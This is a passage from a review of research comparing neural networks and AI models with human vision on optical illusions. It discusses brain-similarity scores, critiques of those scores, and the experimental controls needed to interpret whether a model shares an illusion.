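They also describe experiments in which this happened with networks. In one, researchers added to each photograph a small patch of pixels whose position indicated the object's category, and the network learned to use the patches. The researchers then compared the network's responses with recordings from the part of a monkey's visual cortex that responds to objects. For every pair of pictures, they measured how far apart the responses were in the network and in the monkey, and correlated the two sets of distances. When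 they arranged the patches so that categories with similar responses in the monkey had patches close together, the correlation was about as high as for networks trained on ordinary photographs. A network can therefore correlate highly with the monkey's responses even if it ignores the objects.

The similarity method used by Ward and by Sun and Dekel has the same weakness because it also relies on distances between activations, though Sun and Dekel's control pictures reduce the risk.

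The rankings are also unstable. Bowers and colleagues mention a network that ranked in the top 10 at predicting one set of recordings from the first visual area of the cortex and outside the top 110 on another. Untrained networks, which can't identify any picture, often predict brain recordings fairly well too.

Bowers and colleagues criticise scores that average over many uncontrolled pictures, and they recommend experiments that change one thing at a time, as illusion studies with matched controls do. They also complain that modellers have ignored most illusions, although illusions have been central to psychological theories of vision. PredNet, the video predictor, shows some human-like illusions but ranked only 177th of 216 networks on Brain-Score when they wrote, so illusion tests and averaged scores can favour different networks.

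An illusion study may still not test enough to show that a model sees as people do. For example, the single percentage that each method received on BRI3L doesn't show which feature of the pictures produced the darkening. Bowers and colleagues point out that an earlier study of the Thatcher illusion in networks didn't test whether the effect was stronger for faces than for other things distorted in a similar way, as it is in people. Fukiage's experiment with image generators used only faces in its Thatcher task, so it didn't test this either.

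### Do models and people err alike because they learn from the same world?

Several researchers have replied to this criticism, though some accept much of it. Wichmann et al. (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, agree that current networks fail many psychological tests but warn against treating the failures as permanent. For example, networks used to show a texture bias, but some recent ones have a human-like shape bias instead. The warning is fair, but it does little to show that networks that pass such tests see as people do, since blurring the input can also raise shape bias.

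Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, accept that networks often match human accuracy using strategies unlike people's, and they find that this mismatch is getting worse as networks grow. They propose to fix it through training data and learning algorithms.

Models and people may make the same errors because they learn from the same visual world. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (2025), a review, suggests that large collections of real-world images can teach a model biases like those that evolution gave people. It adds that models and people must both generalise from ambiguous or partial input, and so may arrive at similar shortcuts. Ranka and Chopra likewise suggest that illusions may be a necessary consequence of learning the statistics of natural scenes efficiently.

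If this is right, a network without human-like processing will share people's illusions more often than the coin toss in the odds example assumes. That gives us more reason to expect the same errors, but it makes a shared error weaker evidence of a shared computation. Similarly, two accountants who use the same out-of-date tax table will make the same mistakes, even if one works on paper and the other with a spreadsheet.

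If this explanation is right, copies of a network trained on the same pictures should make the same errors, but the ten new copies of PredNet often disagreed about which way a still figure turned. Changing the training pictures should also change the errors, and the errors did change when a masked autoencoder learned from texforms instead of photographs. So training pictures can affect an illusion, but they don't always determine it.

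Fukiage also notes in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* that modern training sets may reflect human preferences as well as the statistics of the visual world. People take photographs, choose which to publish and often retouch them, so a model could pick up a human bias from those choices. To separate the two influences, someone could train one copy of a model on unselected, unretouched pictures from automatic cameras and another on pictures that people took and chose.

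De Vries, Flachot and colleagues (2023) defend networks on different grounds in *A deep new look at color*, a commentary printed with the article by Bowers and colleagues. They warn that experiments on one isolated feature can differ greatly from natural vision. They consider networks useful for studying how a task shapes the mechanisms that carry it out, because researchers can change the input or the task and observe what develops. This gives illusions a more modest role, since an illusion that appears after one kind of training but not another can suggest a hypothesis about human vision, which scientists would then have to test on people.

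### What does a missing illusion show?

The odds example, in which one miss divided the odds by five, assumed a test good enough for a human-like mechanism to show the illusion 90% of the time. If differences between the human and the network experiment reduce this to 60%, neither result changes the odds much. A miss multiplies them by 0.8 (0.4/0.5) and a match by 1.2 (0.6/0.5).

The input is one source of such differences. People move their eyes, and a picture's effect on them depends on how far away it is. In the small check that Sun and Dekel ran on themselves, the picture was 10 centimetres wide and about 50 centimetres from their eyes, so it covered roughly 11 degrees of their visual field. The network received it as 224 by 224 pixels, with bars 5 pixels wide. A network has no viewing distance, so nothing determines which pixel size corresponds to what people see. Researchers should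 therefore test a figure at several sizes before claiming that a network lacks the illusion, especially since the smallest restoration networks showed some illusions only with small targets.

The task can also make an illusion unlikely, as when a denoiser receives an almost clean picture. In the discussion by Lonnqvist and colleagues, the psychologist Chaz Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and networks fair: putting human limits on the network, putting the network's limits on people, and adapting the task to each. For illusions, that could mean blurring the network's input to match the eye, or showing people the figure so briefly that they can't move their eyes.

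Before they interpret a miss, researchers also need to know that the model can detect a real difference. Watanabe's results with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 include an instructive pair. When the question first stated the true answer and then asked how the figure looked, neither the Jastrow figure nor the vertical-horizontal figure produced answers that followed the inducers, whichever model answered and whether or not it used thinking. The control pictures, with a neutral question, give a reason to treat the two misses differently:

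| Figure | Correct on equal targets | Correct on a real 10% difference |
|---|---|---|
| Jastrow | 100% | 100% |
| Vertical-horizontal | 57% | 87% |

The models had no trouble with the Jastrow controls, so we can probably learn something about them from their failure to show the Jastrow illusion. We can learn little from their failure to show the vertical-horizontal illusion, because they often got even the controls wrong and Watanabe isn't sure which way people would see the reversed version. A 10% difference is also too large to check for effects as weak as the 1% that Ward measured in people for this illusion.

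A model that succeeds on controls may be unable to make the same comparison when the inducers are present. In VI-Probe, Sun and colleagues found that models that ranked second to fourth on the controls ranked eleventh to fifteenth on the illusions.

A model that passes these checks but doesn't show the illusion doesn't make the error that most people make on that figure. It could still use the same computation as people if that computation doesn't always produce the illusion. Some people don't see certain illusions, and we don't usually conclude that they see in a fundamentally different way.

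### Which controls rule out what?

The table assumes that the effect survives each control, meaning that the result is what researchers would expect if the illusion were real:

| Control | What it rules out | What could still explain the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inducer removed | A bias that is there without the inducer, such as one from the position of the targets | Extra clutter from the inducer; recognition of the famous figure |
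| Inducer reversed | A fixed preference for one side or one answer | A learned rule about which side people choose |
| Real physical difference | Inability to detect the property; always answering "equal" | Failure to compare the targets once the inducers are back |
| Untrained network | The architecture alone | Either the training task or the training pictures |
| Random channels switched off | General damage to the network | Channels that carry some other difference between the targets |
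| Simple filter model | That particular filter, if it fails where the network matches people | A more elaborate filter |
| Graded strength | An all-or-nothing response to the figure | Anything else that grows with the inducer, such as the number of changed pixels |
| Human data on the same pictures | A drawing that doesn't mislead people, or misleads them the other way | A different computation with the same results |

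Removing and reversing the inducer, adding a real difference and collecting human data mainly support the claim that the model makes the same error as people. The other four controls help identify what produces the error, which is necessary but not sufficient for claiming that the model and people use the same computation. None of the controls in the table tests whether the model experiences the illusion.

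The controls work best together. Ranka and Chopra found a graded response to the Ebbinghaus figure that would have looked like a learned illusion if they hadn't also tested untrained copies. But even when an untrained network shows no effect, the trained one may not have learned its illusion from natural pictures in particular, since training on any pictures might have produced it. Testing that requires a second network with the same design, trained on different pictures.

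Even a study with many controls may lack human data. Ranka and Chopra ran five of the eight controls but used a filter model in place of human observers, and Watanabe collected no human data either. Without such data, researchers have to assume that a newly drawn figure misleads people as much as the textbook version does.

Comparing a model with people's average response isn't enough either. Fukiage's lighting experiment tested whether the models whose losses rose most when a picture became physically inconsistent also agreed best with people about which pictures looked wrong. For shadows they did, with a correlation of 0.81 across the 25 models. For reflections the correlation was −0.37, with an interval from −0.70 to 0.36, so there was no sign that models with stronger responses agreed better with people. A model can react strongly to the pictures as a group and still disagree with people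 about which ones look most unnatural, and only ratings of each picture can show this.
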